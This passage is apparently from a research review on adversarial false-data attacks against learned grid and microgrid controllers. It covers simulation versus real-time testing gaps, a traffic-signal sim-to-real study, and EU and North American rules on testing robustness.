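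Researchers who tested only the general-purpose attacks would have concluded that voltage recovery was safe. Those attacks may still have harmed customers, because the reward also penalises shedding load. If the policy disconnected more customers than necessary, voltage would have recovered well but unserved energy would have increased. A redesigned attack should therefore target the harm the new test measures.

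Wan and colleagues also used attacks designed for one policy against two others, and the ratio rose by about 27 and 15 percentage points. They leave a fuller treatment of the grid's physical constraints to future work. A natural next test would be to redesign the attack so that the false readings have to agree with each other.

A redesigned attack isn't always stronger, though. Shereen and colleagues trained an attack for each of four controllers in a dynamic simulation of a microgrid, then tried every attack on every controller. Against one of the learned controllers, the attack trained for it moved the voltage by 0.048 p.u., while an attack trained for a conventional controller moved it by 0.066. They think the conventional controller's smoother responses made it easier to learn an effective attack. Researchers should therefore try the original attack, the redesigned one and attacks trained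 for other controllers, and report the worst result.

Training an attack on hardware may not be practical if the episodes are long. Shereen and colleagues trained each attack for 20,000 episodes of 1.2 seconds, or less than seven hours of simulated time. An attacker that needed 20,000 episodes of a week each would have to train for more than 380 years on a real-time simulator. Researchers would then have to search for attacks in a faster simulator and try only the strongest ones on the hardware. If those attacks had little effect there, it may just be because they were developed in a different setting.

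### Attacks in dynamic, real-time and hardware tests

Two other recent studies report that attacks made microgrids with learned controllers unstable. In *Impact Analysis of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Wide-Area Microgrid Control* (2025), simultaneous attacks on several of a controller's inputs and outputs briefly destabilized voltage and frequency. Subtle attacks reduced performance without triggering conventional monitoring, while very large false readings left the controller without usable readings but were easier for operators to notice.

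In *Vulnerability Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Distributed Secondary Voltage Control in Microgrids*, Taher and Sarwat (2026) simulated a 14-bus microgrid with six energy sources connected through inverters. False measurements and altered voltage commands both disrupted the learned controllers and led to instability. The disruption from altered commands is weak evidence that learning makes a controller more vulnerable, because the altered commands take effect after the policy has made its decision and could disrupt a conventional controller in the same way.

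Shereen and colleagues' learned controllers, which were more resilient, used only local readings. Those that Taher and Sarwat studied relied on shared measurements, which may have made the false data more harmful. One could test this by running the same kind of controller with local readings and then with shared ones.

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) is one of the closest examples of an attack on a learned controller in a real-time set-up. The researchers trained a neural network to control a solar inverter's voltage and ran it on a PC connected to an RTDS simulator, which simulated the inverter and the rest of the microgrid. A safety program switches to a conventional controller when the network proposes a dangerous action.

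Damare and colleagues used the network's gradients to search for harmful inputs, starting from 100,000 states for each of three versions of the microgrid, and found eight, six and five. Every one of these led to a voltage more than 3% from nominal without the safety program, but none did with it. The search found harmful inputs from at most 0.008% of the starting states, though another search method might have found more. They point out that their attack changes all the inputs at once, which a real attacker might not be able to do.

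The real-time set-up revealed a delay that would not have appeared in an ordinary simulation. A round trip between RTDS and the PC took 4.34 milliseconds, but the controller was supposed to act every 3.2 milliseconds, so each action arrived one step late. Most of the delay came from the network connection, because the PC was off campus. Without an attack, the learned controller still performed well. In the simplest version of the microgrid, it brought the voltage to its target in 68 milliseconds on average, compared with 102 for the conventional controller.

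Damare and colleagues also compared RTDS with the simpler MATLAB model they used for training. The inverter's voltage differed by only 0.04% to 0.12% on average. But the conventional controller was running during this comparison, so the two models' results might still diverge when the learned policy performs badly. Damare and colleagues don't specify which simulator they used to confirm the harm from the attacks, so we can't tell whether the extra realism made the attacks more or less effective.

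They then retrained the network on the harmful inputs. In the better versions of this procedure, none of those inputs still caused a violation. This is encouraging, but they don't report searching for new inputs that harm the retrained network, which would be a harder test.

Several other hardware-in-the-loop or real-time studies use learning for defence:

- *ROAM* (2026) keeps changing the identifiers of measurement devices so that an attacker loses track of them. On a simulated 118-bus network with 18 virtual devices and one real one, it neutralised 290 of 342 attacked data frames. Each change left an average gap of 78 milliseconds in a three-second cycle, and the longest gap was 383 milliseconds. A simulation in which changes take effect instantly would not show these gaps.
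- In *Resilient Control of Networked Microgrids using Vertical Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2023), attackers lower the voltage settings of all the inverters that maintain the microgrids' voltage. Inverters without learned controllers lost stability, while those with them kept their voltages within bounds.
- *Smart Grid Security* (2024) trains a policy to activate protection schemes during attacks on 14-, 37- and 39-bus networks.

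These results suggest that learned software can run fast enough to be useful on a grid, but they don't show what happens when false data mislead it. *MISGUIDE* (2024) tests attacks on frequency control in hardware-in-the-loop simulations of the 39-bus network. The attacks are designed to trip frequency relays as quickly as possible. The paper does not present the target as a learned controller, but researchers could adapt its approach to one.

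### Separate the gaps: lessons from traffic lights

A realistic setting can differ from a simulator in what the controller observes, how its actions take effect, how the system responds and what counts as success. *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) tests these four differences separately for learned traffic-light controllers.

They train each controller in one environment and run it in a second one, which stands in for the real world. They first calibrate the two so that a controller achieves nearly the same travel times and traffic flow in both. Any later drop in performance should come from the change they introduce rather than other differences between the simulators. They use ten road networks and 33 settings: 16 for observations, nine for actions, four for the system's response and four for the reward.

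| Gap | What *Sim2Signal* changes | A possible grid equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Noise, failed detectors, shorter detection range | Missing or late readings, errors from the state estimator |
| Action | Delays of 20 to 60 seconds, forbidden signal changes | Delays in breakers and tap changers, rejected commands |
| Transition (how the system responds) | Driving behaviour, vehicle loads, rain, snow | Inertia, relays, how demand responds to voltage |
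| Reward | Emissions, safety and fairness as well as efficiency | Unserved energy and equipment wear instead of the benchmark's score |

All four gaps made the controllers perform worse. Delayed actions reduced performance the most, and rules against certain signal changes were among the least harmful. Among the observation gaps, a shorter detection range was typically worse than failed detectors.

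Al Rafi and colleagues also tested 18 methods for closing the gaps. Delays were the most harmful problem but also one of the easiest to fix, so the size of a gap did not reliably predict how well the methods would work. The best methods generally estimated what had changed, for example by predicting what the traffic would be when a delayed action took effect. In some cases, every method did worse than leaving the controller unchanged.

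Delays could matter for grid controllers too, though probably much more for frequency control than for a congestion controller that acts every five minutes. In *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026) give the example of a policy that ignores how long breakers take to operate. Even without an attacker, it might switch several breakers too quickly and cause a short circuit.

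Researchers could introduce each gap with and without the attack and calculate D for each gap. A delay might do little harm by itself but stop the controller from recovering after a false reading. It might also reduce the attack's harm if accurate data returned in time to cancel a bad action.

The analogy with traffic has limits. The "real world" in *Sim2Signal* is still a simulator, and the faults follow fixed rules or chance, whereas an attacker would choose the most harmful ones. Each published value comes from a single run, so small differences between settings may be noise. A power grid can also collapse in seconds, while traffic jams build up over minutes and a jam at one junction doesn't switch off the traffic lights at the next.

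The gaps may also interact, so after testing each one separately, researchers should test the most plausible combinations. The Iberian blackout involved high voltage, badly set protection and a shortage of voltage control, and a test that introduced only one of these might have found no serious problem.

### What regulators ask for

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest requirements on high-risk systems, which include AI used as a safety component in electricity supply. A learned controller that prevents overloads might well qualify, while one that only reduces losses might not.

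Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level. Tjhay and colleagues note that it covers attempts to corrupt the training data and attacks that use "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which clearly include false measurements. But the Act has no detailed method for measuring robustness. The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 defines useful properties, such as whether a system's output stays stable when its inputs change, but it mainly concerns classification and regression and lacks performance metrics for these properties.

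Tjhay and colleagues designed measures for learned congestion controllers to fill this gap. These measures could help with an official assessment, but a good score in Grid2Op would not show how a controller handles conditions that Grid2Op leaves out.

The requirements for high-risk systems don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, such as electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

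In North America, two of NERC's mandatory standards are relevant, although neither is specifically about AI. CIP-010 requires owners of the most critical control systems to actively test them for vulnerabilities at least once every 36 months, where technically feasible. If they use a test environment, they must document how it differs from the real system and how they accounted for the differences. These requirements concern the computers and software, not the physics of a simulated grid.

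MOD-033 comes closer to a rule on simulator fidelity because it requires grid planners to compare their power flow and dynamic models with the grid's actual behaviour, normally at least every two years. The planners decide how large a difference is acceptable, and the standard doesn't require anyone to use these models when testing attacks on a controller.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in 2025. This voluntary guidance for operators of industrial systems covers whether AI is suitable for a task, how to oversee and test it, and how to keep the system safe if the AI fails. It does not include a technical specification for grid simulators.

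None of these documents sets a minimum fidelity for simulated attacks on learned controllers. A supplier could test a controller on a 14-bus network with hourly steps and call the result evidence of robustness. Regulators could make such evidence much more useful by extending the approach of CIP-010 to the grid model. Anyone who submits a simulated attack test would then have to list how the simulated grid differs from the real one and how they allowed for each difference.
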